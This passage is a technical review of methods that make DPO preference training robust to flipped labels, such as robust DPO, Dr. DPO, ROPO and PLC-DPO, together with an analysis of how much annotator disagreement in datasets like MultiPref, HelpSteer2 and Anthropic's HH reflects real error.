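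### When the model is wrong to doubt a label

Each of these losses discounts labels that contradict the model, so it helps only to the extent that the model is right when it disagrees with a label. Suppose a model has a margin of −4 on some type of pair, and 90% of the labels on that type are right. If each step moves the margin in proportion to the average pull, the model takes about 7 times as long to return to zero under the sigmoid loss as under the logistic loss, even after scaling the two to pull equally hard at zero. From a margin of −8, it takes about 180 times as long, so a training run of ordinary length might never correct the mistake.

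DPO has some built-in protection because every margin starts at zero, where the sigmoid loss has its largest gradient. But if the early updates mainly teach the model that longer responses are better, labels that correctly favour a short response move into the left tail of the loss and lose their influence before the model has learned why they were right.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), which tries to correct labels, deals with this problem by starting with ordinary DPO, because margins are unreliable early in training. Luo and colleagues prove that their method finds flipped labels, but the proof assumes an initial fit that already points in the right direction. Liang and colleagues keep some of the logistic loss in ROPO, partly because its stronger pull may be useful when labels are clean. This also lets the model correct confident mistakes. The pull of 0.25 that keeps ROPO from being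 redescending is about 14 times the sigmoid loss's pull at a margin of −4.

Even a good starting model would misjudge whether some labels were flipped, because one label contains little information. Luo and colleagues proved that when flipped and intact labels are equally common, even someone who knew the true scores would misjudge whether a label was flipped at least 1/(1 + e^|d|) of the time, where d is the gap between the true scores. This minimum error rate is 12% at a gap of 2 and 38% at a gap of 0.5.

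The problem remains when flips are rarer. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and 10% of their labels are then flipped. If a label contradicts the true order, the chance that it was flipped is 86% at a score gap of 4, 45% at a gap of 2 and 15% at a gap of 0.5. So if the model's scores are right, a label that strongly contradicts them is probably flipped, while mild contradictions mostly reflect the randomness of close choices. Redescending losses partly account for this difference because they have large gradients near a margin of zero, so mild contradictions still influence training.

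### Tests by other groups

Cho and colleagues compared ROPO and Dr. DPO with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback without flipping any labels. Averaged over seven benchmarks, ROPO's responses beat DPO's 51% of the time with Qwen2.5-1.5B, 60% with Phi-2 and 59% with Qwen2.5-7B. Dr. DPO's win rates were 51%, 51% and 47%, so it gained almost nothing overall. ROPO's advantage also depended on the judge. With Qwen2.5-7B, its win rate on the Vicuna questions was 72% with the main judge and 55% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

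Because Dr. DPO discounts labels much as the sigmoid loss does, its weak results suggest that discounting alone may do little for data with their original labels. Cho and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, but they had no obvious reason to favour ROPO over Dr. DPO.

Dr. DPO did worse when the label errors followed a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes training Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH data with two kinds of flips, random and dependent on response length. When the length-dependent flips reached 20% or more, Dr. DPO's accuracy collapsed below that of plain DPO, probably because the model learned the length pattern early and then discounted the correct labels that contradicted it. Nishimori, Fujisawa, Liang and their colleagues added only random flips in their experiments, the kind for which the symmetry proof holds, so their results don't show whether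 SymPO, Hölder-DPO or ROPO would fail in the same way.

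## Can the logistic loss be kept and the labels corrected instead?

Developers can keep the logistic loss if labels flip at random and the developers know roughly how often. Conservative DPO and robust DPO both build an assumed flip rate into DPO's loss, but they change its slope in opposite directions. Newer methods estimate how reliable each pair is. They improve results a lot when researchers flip labels on purpose, but often much less on a dataset's original labels.

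### Two corrections with opposite slopes

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing. If the assumed flip rate is e, each label counts as a vote of 1 − e for the response labelled better and e for the other. With ℓ for the logistic loss, the new loss is

$$(1-e)\,\ell(m) + e\,\ell(-m)$$

Robust DPO, from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), subtracts the second term and rescales:

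$$L(m) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}$$

The subtraction cancels the effect of random flips on average. A pair has loss L(m) with probability 1 − e and L(−m) with probability e. In the expected loss, the ℓ(−m) terms cancel, leaving exactly ℓ(m), DPO's loss on the correct label. Plain DPO and conservative DPO don't have this property, and *Provably Robust DPO* calls both biased.

Since ℓ(−m) equals ℓ(m) + m, both corrections add a straight line to DPO's loss. Conservative DPO is ℓ(m) + em, and robust DPO is ℓ(m) − em/(1 − 2e). Robust DPO therefore adds a multiple of the unhinged loss, and conservative DPO subtracts one. Each shifts the pull by an amount that doesn't depend on the margin.

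| Pull | Firmly contradicted pair | Margin of 0 | Fully fitted pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conservative, e = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 (backwards) |
| Robust, e = 0.1 | 1.125 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Robust, e = 0.4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |

For a pair that appears once in the data, conservative DPO raises the margin to log((1 − e)/e), about 2.2 when e is 0.1, and lowers it if it goes higher. It will therefore fit a flipped label up to that margin. Robust DPO keeps raising the margin without limit, and at the same e, a flipped label that the model has already memorised keeps pulling at about 0.125 however large the margin becomes.

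Robust DPO's guarantee applies to the average over many labels. The earlier example of 95 correct pairs and five flipped ones shows this, with e set to the true flip rate of 0.05.

| Flipped share of the pull | Correct +2, flipped −2 | Correct +4, flipped −4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28% | 74% |
| Conservative | 39% | correct pairs pull backwards |
| Robust | 22% | 43% |

Under robust DPO, the flipped pairs' share of the pull can approach 50% at such mirrored margins but never exceed it. If the pairs share features, the total pull in the right direction equals that of 100 correct labels. Conservative DPO increases the flipped share because it subtracts the same amount from the weak pull of the correct pairs as from the strong pull of the flipped ones. Its benefit is in the right tail, where it limits how far any label can move the model.

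Long and Servedio's theorem also doesn't apply to the robust DPO loss, which is convex but falls without limit instead of approaching zero. With the right flip rate and enough data, a linear model trained with this loss would rank their four pairs correctly.

Experiments with random flips favour robust DPO, but their results for conservative DPO conflict. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) flipped 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions and responses. With LLaMA2-7B, the win rate was 56.8% for DPO, 60.5% for conservative DPO and 62.1% for robust DPO. But in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) found that conservative DPO lost to plain DPO at every flip rate they tried. On summaries of Reddit posts with 20% of labels flipped, it won 14% of comparisons, lost 36% and tied the rest, while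 robust DPO won 45% and lost 13%.

Part of that gap may come from step size. When e is 0.4, robust DPO's first update is 25 times as large as conservative DPO's (a pull of 2.5 against 0.1), although Adam removes much of the difference. IPO, which also stops at a finite margin, did worse than DPO in the same tests. Methods that cap the margin may have moved the model too little in one pass through the data.

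### Guessing the flip rate

Few developers know their flip rate, and Liang and colleagues cite studies in which preference noise ranges from 20% to 40%. Robust DPO's constant extra pull is 0.33 at 20% and 2 at 40%, so a developer's guess within that range can change the pull sixfold.

Take a type of pair on which all careful annotators agree, with plenty of labels, 20% of them flipped. With clean labels, the best margin would have no upper limit. The two corrections lead to these margins:

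| Assumed flip rate | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 0.75 | no limit, pull fades to zero |
| 30% | 0.49 | no limit, average pull stays above 0.25 |

Conservative DPO counts the noise twice, because flipped labels have already lowered the best margin to 1.39 and label smoothing lowers it further. The ranking remains correct for any assumed flip rate below one half, so a wrong guess at the rate affects only the model's confidence.

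A developer who is unsure of the noise rate is safer guessing low with robust DPO. A guess that is too low does little harm, because the loss still corrects part of the noise. If the guess is too high, the average loss has no minimum. With an assumed rate a and a true rate e, the average pull towards the majority label never falls below (a − e)/(1 − 2a), so the model keeps moving towards that label until early stopping or some other limit halts it.

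Even with the right average flip rate, the correction can fail when flips depend on the content of a pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested this on UltraFeedback with Pythia-1B, a small language model. Robust DPO was more accurate than DPO with 10% of labels flipped (65.9% against 61.8%) but less accurate with 40% flipped (47.7% against 51.9%). Their procedure flipped every pair of certain kinds and none of the rest. Robust DPO adds the same pull toward the given label on every pair, so it strengthens whole groups of wrong labels.

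### Dr. DPO compares each pair with its batch

Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), needs no assumed flip rate and adds a single line of code to DPO. It multiplies each pair's usual pull by

$$\frac{p^{1/\beta'}}{\text{batch average of } p^{1/\beta'}}$$

where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled choice. In a batch with three pairs at a margin of +2 and one at −2, and with β′ at 1, the weights are 1.28 for the first three and 0.17 for the last. All four then pull at 0.15, while DPO would give them 0.12 and 0.88.

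Dr. DPO takes its name from distributionally robust optimisation, which usually guards against the worst mixture of examples close to the observed data. Its formula shifts weight in the opposite direction, towards pairs whose labels the model already assigns a high probability.

Dr. DPO divides each pair's weight by the batch average, so it discounts a label only relative to the others in its batch. If the model firmly contradicts every label in a batch, all the weights are 1 and the labels affect the model as strongly as in DPO, whereas under the sigmoid loss they would have almost no effect. Dr. DPO can therefore recover when the model is wrong about everything, but less easily when it is wrong about one kind of pair, because the other pairs raise the average and so lower the weights of the pairs it has wrong.

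That weakness is consistent with how poorly the method handles length-dependent flips. *Learning Where It Matters* reports that, at a 40% flip rate, the method's accuracy falls from 58.8% with random flips to 44.9% with length-dependent ones, while DPO's falls from 57.0% to 52.0%.

### A flip rate for each pair or each annotator

Xu and colleagues let the flip rate vary from pair to pair. They train the model to predict the label as recorded, flips included, so p in the logistic loss becomes (1 − e)p + e(1 − p). With one fixed e, this is Christiano and colleagues' assumption that some answers are random. The pull is

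$$\frac{(1-2e)\,p}{(1-2e)\,p + e}\,(1-p)$$

For any e between zero and one half, this approaches zero in the left tail, so correcting the labels produces a redescending loss. If e is one half, the pair has no effect, and if e is higher, the model learns the reverse of the label.

When correct and flipped pairs have margins of equal size and opposite sign, this loss gives flipped pairs the same share of the pull as robust DPO does. With correct pairs at +2, flipped pairs at −4 and e still at 0.05, the flipped pairs' share is 10% under this loss and 24% under robust DPO.

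A logistic regression estimates the flip rate from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable they are under the model, and their implicit rewards. After a warm-up, training alternates between this regression and the language model. With 20% of labels flipped on a version of Anthropic's data, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

| Accuracy on UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
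|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

Accuracy is no lower with 40% of the labels flipped than with 20%, so the method must have undone most of the flips. The test made this fairly easy, because Xu and colleagues first removed pairs with close scores, then used a logistic model of the same kind to choose which labels to flip. But they also made the task harder for their method by giving it only the length features.

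The regression also can't represent a common error, which is mistakenly favouring the longer response, as skimming annotators would. Its features are averages and absolute differences, so they stay the same when the two responses swap places. It can therefore learn that annotators make more mistakes when the lengths differ a lot, but not that those mistakes favour the longer response.

*RE-PO* (2025) ties reliability to the annotator. It builds on a method that statisticians devised in the 1970s for combining the judgments of unreliable observers. The first step estimates the chance c that each label is correct. If an annotator is right with probability r, Bayes' rule gives

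$$c = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + (1-r)(1-p)}$$

The second step trains the model with weight c on the label and 1 − c on its reverse, and the two steps repeat. With the logistic loss, the pull is c − p, the same as in Xu and colleagues' method if e = 1 − r. The two methods take the flip rate from different sources.

*RE-PO* reports gains of up to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2. When Cho and colleagues retested the method on UltraFeedback with Qwen2.5-7B, it won only 43% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons against DPO. Its win rate in their tests averaged 49% across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. UltraFeedback may suit RE-PO poorly because GPT-4 is the only annotator whose reliability the method could estimate.

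### Clean, flipped or uninformative

PLC-DPO, by Cho and colleagues, adds a third possibility, that a label gives little evidence either way. It standardises each pair's margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running measure of spread. It then uses the result, z, to split the pair's weight among three states. A high z favours "clean", a low z favours "flipped", and a z near zero favours "tie". The clean part gets DPO's usual loss, the flipped part gets the same loss in reverse, and the tie part pulls the margin towards zero. For pairs with no clear state, the loss stays close to ordinary DPO's.

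Because z measures a pair's margin relative to the average, PLC-DPO can treat a label as flipped even when the model ranks the two responses the same way the label does. If the average margin is 2 and the spread is 1, a pair with a margin of +0.5 has a z of −1.5. With the settings from the main experiments and equal starting probabilities for the three states, PLC-DPO puts 98% of that pair's weight on "flipped".

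Something like this may have happened in one of the diagnostic tests. When Cho and colleagues flipped the labels of 5% of pairs, choosing hard ones, "flipped" was the leading state for 26% of all pairs. The labels they had actually flipped got a lower average flip weight than the rest (0.07 against 0.28). With 30% flipped, the flipped labels correctly got the higher average (0.55 against 0.43). The gap was wider in a separate test with 20% of labels flipped (0.47 against 0.20).

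They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on two other datasets, Nectar and ORPO-mix, and compared each method with DPO trained on the same labels:

| Win rate against DPO | Nectar, no flips | Nectar, 30% flipped | ORPO-mix, no flips | ORPO-mix, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | 46.0% | 55.1% | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 46.2% | 54.3% | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| ROPO | 25.9% | 69.3% | 50.3% | 68.7% |
| PLC-DPO | 50.0% | 72.3% | 50.9% | 69.5% |

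ROPO nearly matches PLC-DPO once 30% of labels are wrong, but performs very poorly on Nectar's original labels. PLC-DPO's main advantage here is that it does no harm when few labels need correcting.

The tie state matters when many pairs are uninformative. After Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs of equally rated responses, PLC-DPO beat DPO 68.5% of the time, while RE-PO beat it 51.6% of the time. The tie state's average weight was only slightly higher on pairs where annotators split (0.090) than on pairs where they were unanimous (0.081).

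### Learning the weights

Qu and colleagues replace fixed formulas with a small network that takes the two responses' implicit rewards and outputs a weight for the pair. To train it without clean labels, they translate a prompt into Chinese and back and check whether the language model still ranks the same response higher. The small network learns to give more weight to pairs that make the language model's rankings more consistent.

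This signal has a blind spot. Only the prompt changes, so a model that always prefers the longer response will be perfectly consistent.

The tests used Llama-2-7B and randomly flipped preference labels. Each score is 1 plus the share of wins over DPO minus the share of losses, so a score of 1 means parity.

| Score against DPO | Summaries, 20% | 30% | 40% | Dialogue, 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
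| Dr. DPO | 1.44 | 1.52 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| Fixed weight, p | 1.44 | 1.53 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.20 |
| Learned weight | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.24 |

The fixed weight gives each pair the same gradient as the sigmoid loss, and it scores almost the same as Dr. DPO, which has a similar formula. Learning the weights clearly improves the scores in only two of the six columns.

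The method's advantage over DPO also can't come entirely from telling intact pairs from flipped ones. On dialogue with 40% of labels flipped, it still beat DPO even though its learned weights averaged 0.52 for intact pairs and 0.50 for flipped pairs.

### Stress tests and single tokens

GAPO, the method in *Learning Where It Matters*, gives less weight to pairs whose margins drop a lot under a small change to the model's parameters. For each batch, it uses the change that would lower the average margin fastest. GAPO roughly doubles the time per training step.

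GAPO's weights are only weakly able to identify wrong labels. With 20% of labels flipped at random, only 30% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth had flipped labels. Under length-dependent flips, GAPO was more accurate than Dr. DPO at a flip rate of 20% (58.3% against 49.2%), but at 40% it did no better than plain DPO, at 52.0%.

PORT, by Zhu and colleagues, works on tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A response labelled worse may still contain sound passages, so PORT weights each position separately. It ranks all the tokens in a batch by the probability the model gives them, then compares the ranks of the preferred and rejected responses' tokens at each position. If the rejected token ranks higher, PORT lowers the weight for that position. (The overview diagram reverses the sign, but the formula and the explanation agree on this direction.) The comparison is rather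 arbitrary, because the fifth token of one response often has nothing to do with the fifth token of the other.

With 30% of AlpacaFarm's labels flipped, PORT's win rate was 67.6% with LLaMA2-7B, about 11 points above DPO and 5.5 above robust DPO. With Qwen3-4B, it was 53.6%, against 46.3% for DPO and 52.5% for Dr. DPO. The weights may not explain all of the improvement. At the chosen settings they can range only from 1.1 to 2.0, with 1.5 in the middle, and they multiply the log-ratios inside the margin. This weighting is close to raising beta by half, and changing beta alone can change results.

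### From artificial flips to the original labels

Three of these methods have results both with and without added flips:

| Gain over DPO, in percentage points | Original labels | With added flips |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, accuracy on UltraFeedback | +4.8 | +18.9 (40% flipped) |
| Xu and colleagues, win rate on UltraFeedback | −0.2 | +5.5 (40% flipped) |
| PLC-DPO, win rate on Nectar | 0.0 | +22.3 (30% flipped) |
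| GAPO, accuracy on Anthropic's data | +3.5 | +2.8 (40% flipped at random) |

Most of the gain in the first three rows appears only after researchers deliberately corrupt the labels. GAPO's gain is slightly larger without the corruption, so it probably doesn't come mainly from correcting flipped labels.

PLC-DPO has the strongest evidence for carrying over to real label noise. On Anthropic's original dialogue data, which is known for inconsistent labels, it beat DPO 56.5% of the time. On UltraFeedback's original labels, its win rate averaged 60.7% across three models. Cho and colleagues also compared its flip weights with the rankings of a separate reward model, which contradicted 23% of the labels. In 78% of comparisons, a pair with a contradicted label had a higher flip weight than a pair without one.

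However, a reward model from the same family also judged the final responses, so reversing labels that conflict with its scores would naturally raise the win rate. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, PLC-DPO's win rate with Qwen2.5-7B fell from 61% to 57% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 77% to 61% on the 80 Vicuna questions. Retraining also changes the results, since DPO averaged only 41% over three random seeds on the Vicuna questions against its own first run.

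Random flips are easy to detect because they affect obvious pairs as often as close ones, and a wrong label on an obvious pair stands out. Zhu and colleagues derived a condition under which giving less weight to doubtful pairs can be expected to help. With random flips at a rate e, the condition holds only once the model's average probability for the wrong response has fallen below e. If all pairs have the same margin, that margin must exceed log((1 − e)/e), the margin at which conservative DPO stops. Before then, reducing a pair's weight removes more good signal than noise.

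They also considered annotators who err mostly on close calls, one of the two kinds of noise that Im and Li analysed. If the annotators are exactly as uncertain as the model, the two effects cancel and reweighting doesn't help. It does help when the annotators are less certain than the model. In their test of this case, 40% of the labels were wrong, and PORT had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 53.5% for DPO. If a dataset's errors are mostly ordinary close calls, the logistic loss already allows for them, so there may be little left to correct.

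## How much of the disagreement among annotators is error?

Error probably accounts for a minority of the disagreement among annotators. The share is hard to measure because most studies compare one person's label with another's, or with a model's, and neither comparison shows whether a disagreement is a mistake or a difference of opinion. The widely repeated claim that 20% to 40% of preference labels are wrong comes from comparisons of this kind.

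### Several people on the same pair

MultiPref has four labels for each of its 10,461 pairs. According to *ResponseRank*, two come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. For HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset, three to five people rated each response from 1 to 5, so the difference between a person's ratings of two responses shows which one they preferred. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual answers behind both datasets and counted a pair as diverging if people disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

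| | Annotators | Pairs | Diverging pairs | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 189 | about 10,000 | 39% | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | about 1,000 | about 12,000 | 24% | 0.389 |

(*ResponseRank* gives the number of MultiPref annotators as 227.)

The share of diverging pairs can't show how much of the disagreement is error. If four people all preferred the same response but each had a 10% chance of hitting the wrong button, about 34% of pairs would still lack a unanimous label.

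PRISM covers a wider range of people. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as containing the preferences of 1,500 participants from 75 countries. But each participant judged replies in their own conversations, so PRISM has no agreement rate for people who saw the same pair.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who guess will often agree, so researchers usually correct for chance with a statistic called kappa:

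$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than guessing. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions. Excluding ties, two people chose the same response 81% of the time. Two guessers would agree 50% of the time, so kappa is (0.81 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.62. With "tie" as a third option, agreement was 63% and chance agreement 33%, which gives a kappa of 0.45.

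The weighted kappa in the table above also depends on how far apart two people's answers are. It compares the average squared difference between their answers with the average expected by chance, so on a scale from −3 to +3, a disagreement between the two extremes counts nine times as much as one between −1 and +1. MultiPref's value of 0.268 means that the squared differences were on average only 27% smaller than expected by chance.

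### How filtering raises agreement

The HelpSteer datasets have much higher published agreement because Nvidia's researchers removed many of the disagreements first. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team kept only the three closest ratings and the vendor reviewed the annotations. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then collected direct comparisons of the same kind of pairs, with a raw kappa of 0.489. Kappa rose to 0.843 when they kept only the three closest answers and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those differed by more than two points. It rose to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero. Together, the two filters removed about 30% of the pairs.

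Wang and colleagues report a kappa above 0.8 in every subset of HelpSteer3-Preference, which contains 40,476 pairs. For comparison, they list the older dataset's kappa after filtering, 0.878, so the new figures were presumably also calculated after filtering.

With five annotators, the two-point rule never removes a pair. The scale has three grades on each side and no middle option, so at least three of the five people must favour the same response, and their grades can't differ by more than two points. Even five people choosing grades at random would pass. Suppose two people find Response 1 much better (−3 each) and three prefer Response 2 (+1, +2 and +3). The filter keeps only the three positive grades and averages them, so the final label is +2, in favour of Response 2, and doesn't reflect the two strong preferences for Response 1.

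The filter removes both careless answers and sincere minority opinions, so high agreement among the remaining answers doesn't show that the annotators agreed or that the removed answers were mistakes.

### What people disagreed about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by the cause of the disagreement. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

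| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One refusal compared with another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing compared with complying | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
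| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers errors by the language model, such as invented facts, and is not the annotators' error rate. An annotator who overlooks such an error has made a mistake, but two annotators can also notice the same error and disagree about how much it matters. The list has no category for annotators misreading a response or clicking the wrong button.

The other rows may overstate how much disagreement comes from taste. Zhang and colleagues drew up the categories from 100 diverging pairs per dataset and tested them on 50 more, where three of the researchers agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). They also looked only at pairs on which people had disagreed. Most pairs of responses differ in length or format, so a reader looking for a reason for the disagreement will usually find one, even if the real cause was a misclick. Sorting unanimous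 pairs into the same categories would show how often such differences occur without disagreement.

Yeh and colleagues had people re-read part of Anthropic's HH data, where each pair originally had one label, and found some clear mistakes. In one, a user says board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other activities. The reply labelled as better goes on about board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together.

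Yeh and colleagues attributed disagreements among the people re-reading the data to three main causes. In 37% of cases, people differed in how severely they judged the same flaw, in 29% they valued different qualities, and in 28% the question was subjective or lacked context. The first cause matters most when two responses are almost equally good, so it resembles a near tie. The other two are closer to what makes a pair contested.

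These causes add up to 94%, but the remaining 6% is not an estimate of clear mistakes. If the original annotator clearly chose the wrong response, people re-reading the pair would tend to agree that the label was wrong, so clear mistakes end up among the high-agreement pairs, which this breakdown excludes.

Some labels are uninformative without being wrong. The original annotators had no "both are bad" option, so they had to pick one response even when both were bad. In those pairs, 39% of the problems were harmful suggestions and 36% were false or irrelevant content.

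### Would the same person choose again?

The most direct way to measure slips is to show someone the same pair twice, some time apart. If a person has a stable preference and slips with probability e each time, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Someone who reverses their own choice on 10% of pairs would therefore have a slip rate of about 5%. If two different people disagree on 25% of pairs, slips at that rate explain less than half of the disagreement.

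Even this test would overestimate slips, because people also change their answers on near ties and on questions where they have no settled preference.

In the MT-Bench study, when a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgment. People found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. GPT-4 and people differed in 15% of comparisons when ties are excluded and 34% when they are included, so people would have changed roughly 5% to 12% of all their choices.

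That is only a rough guide to the slip rate. A persuasive explanation can change someone's mind about a near tie, which inflates the figure. People were never asked to reconsider slips that matched GPT-4's choice, which lowers it. Still, people stood by about two thirds of the choices that GPT-4 contradicted, even after seeing the case against them.

### Where "20% to 40%" comes from

In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues wrote that 20% to 40% of the annotations in commonly used preference datasets "contain labeling errors". They cited Liang and colleagues, who had applied a broader term, "preference noise", to both human and AI annotators. That term also includes ambiguous preferences.

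Liang and colleagues cite *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which collects ten noise rates or ranges from earlier work. Nine of them concern AI judges or reward models. The only entry about humans lists 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences as noisy and cites the MT-Bench study.

That range matches the study's agreement rates of 81% and 63% subtracted from 100%, so it seems to measure how often two of the 58 labellers disagreed. The study describes these labellers as more skilled than average crowdworkers, but nobody had checked their choices against a correct answer.

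Even if mistakes caused every disagreement, each annotator's error rate would be lower than the disagreement rate, because a mistake by either annotator is enough to make their labels differ. If two annotators make mistakes independently and equally often, 19% disagreement implies that each is wrong about 11% of the time.

The upper figure of 37% mostly reflects ties. Going by the study's vote counts, two people chose opposite responses in only about 13% of comparisons. In roughly another 24%, one person called a tie and the other chose a response, so most of these were probably near ties rather than errors.

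### A quarter of Anthropic's labels

Im and Li, like Fujisawa and colleagues, repeat the claim that more than 25% of the HH labels are noisy or inconsistent. Im and Li cite Yeh and colleagues' re-reading and what appears to be *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the HH data, each in a different random order, and averaged their margins for every pair. The average margin was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so their figure is the share of labels that the models, on average, contradicted after training on them.

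Hölder-DPO's estimate for HH, also about 25%, is not fully independent, because it too comes from a model trained on these labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise estimates "noise ratios" for several datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained model assigns low probability.

Disagreement with a model can still point to real errors. Wang, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel held-out pairs and sorted them by average margin. GPT-4's labels matched 96% of the original labels in the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54% in a group near zero and only 16% in the 500 pairs with the lowest. Reversing the labels in the lowest fifth of the training data also improved the resulting reward model. The labels with the lowest margins in this dataset therefore seem to be wrong more often than right.

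GPT-4 may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward models. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, an AI judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed. A confident verdict from such a judge is therefore weak evidence that people would be unanimous.

On the HH data, Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of pairs. The crowdworkers' error rate would be 37% if the researchers were always right, or about 25% if both groups erred independently and equally often. Both estimates would be lower if some of the disagreement came from differences in taste. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but on different data, so the higher rate may not mean they were more careful.

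### Do wrong labels fall at random?

The proofs for symmetric losses and robust DPO assume that every pair is equally likely to have a flipped label, but annotators clearly disagree more on some pairs than on others.

Much of the disagreement among annotators falls on close pairs. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time when the two models behind the responses were similarly good, and nearly always when one was much better. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that many HH pairs have almost no difference in strength according to ten reward models. In one of these pairs, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both replies just ask what kind the user has in mind.

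Near ties can't explain all of the disagreement. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other. These pairs make up more than a quarter of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and over 60% of those in HelpSteer2.

Some topics also divide people more than others. Refusals and safety cause a lot of disagreement in MultiPref and very little in HelpSteer2, probably because the prompts differ. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to recognise divisive responses and ran it on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Of the 50 prompts it rated most divisive, 21 had both a refusal and a reply that complied, and eight were underspecified.

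Differences in length are the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues found that people often want different amounts of detail. If so, two annotators can disagree about whether a short response is better than a long one without either making an error. Xu and colleagues' method instead assumes that people make more mistakes on long responses because long texts are tiring to read, but the differences in length don't show this.

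It is harder to tell whether a few careless annotators cause much of the disagreement. HelpSteer2's annotators labelled about 75 pairs each and rarely saw the same ones, so there is little basis for comparing them. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. People may favour what they read last, which shuffling the responses would address. The second response may also have come from a stronger model more often, and preferring it for that reason isn't an error.

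### Do reward models notice the split?

A reward model could reflect disagreement by giving contested pairs margins near zero. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small margins could identify pairs on which people had strong opposing preferences. They used models based on Llama-3-8B, some trained on majority labels and others on every individual label. Guessing would score 0.5 on this test.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
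|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Model that also predicts the spread of opinion | 0.615 | 0.582 |

The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing, even when they were trained on the dissenting labels. Their margins were about as large on contested pairs as on pairs where people agreed. A dissenting label can therefore fall far into the left tail, where a method that relies on the margin can't distinguish it from a mistake.

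The model in the last row predicts an average and a variance for each response. It was just as accurate at predicting which response people preferred, but it still identified contested pairs only modestly well. This may be partly because the text of two responses doesn't show how much people will disagree about them.

### A third of the labels can differ without a single slip

Simulated labels let researchers separate noise from error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to score pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and generated Bradley-Terry labels from the scores. Of these labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones.

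No annotator misread anything in this experiment, yet a perfect reward model would contradict 33.6% of the labels, a larger share than the ten reward models contradicted in the HH data. Both responses in each pair came from the same small language model, and a score gap of about 0.7 in every pair would produce the same rate.

The researchers then trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used each model to select the best of many responses. According to their theory, the highest true reward reached this way should grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and 95% with Bradley-Terry labels. For a model about three times as large, the figures were 99% and 96%.

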